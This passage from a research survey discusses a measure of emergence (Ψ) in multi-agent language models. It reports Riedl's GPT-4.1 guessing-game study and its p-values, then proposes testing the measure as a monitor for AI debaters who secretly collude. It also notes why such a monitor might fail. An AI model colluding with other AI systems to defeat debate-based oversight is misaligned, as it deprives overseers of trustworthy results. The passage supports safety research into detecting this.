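Researchers can also apply Ψ to conversations or games between several models. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react in the same way,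 the total keeps overshooting, so they do better with different roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The macro variable was the group's error, the distance between the total and the target. The table shows two results as p-values, the probabilities of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

| Instructions | Ψ above zero | Three agents jointly predict the group's next error |
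|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game only | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.97 (no evidence) |
| Each agent also has a persona | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.85 (no evidence) |
| Personas, and advice to think about what others might do | 0.02 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The evidence for a positive Ψ was therefore weakest in the groups whose members were most closely tied to the group's behaviour. Double counting would produce this pattern, because agents that follow the same signal share information about the group's error. However, the p-values do not measure effect size. A second test, for synergy in pairs of agents, was positive under all three sets of instructions.

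The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models and found similar signs of emergence in the three more capable ones. The study used one game and measured coordination and performance, but no safety outcome.

The clearest potential use of these measures in safety may nevertheless be with groups of agents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when a group of AI agents acts like a single agent with a goal of its own. One of its examples is debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help bring out the truth. The method could fail if the debaters secretly cooperate.

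Researchers could test a measure of emergence on this problem by telling some pairs of debaters to collude and others to compete. They would then check whether the measure identifies the colluders better than simple correlations or a careful reader of the transcripts. None of the studies described here did this. Riedl's results suggest that Ψ would detect collusion poorly, because colluders who follow a shared plan would carry much of the same information. Sample size is also a problem. Only about 3.5% of Riedl's groups had a significantly positive Ψ when tested individually, less than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence for emergence came from pooling hundreds of groups, but a safety monitor would have to judge a single group.
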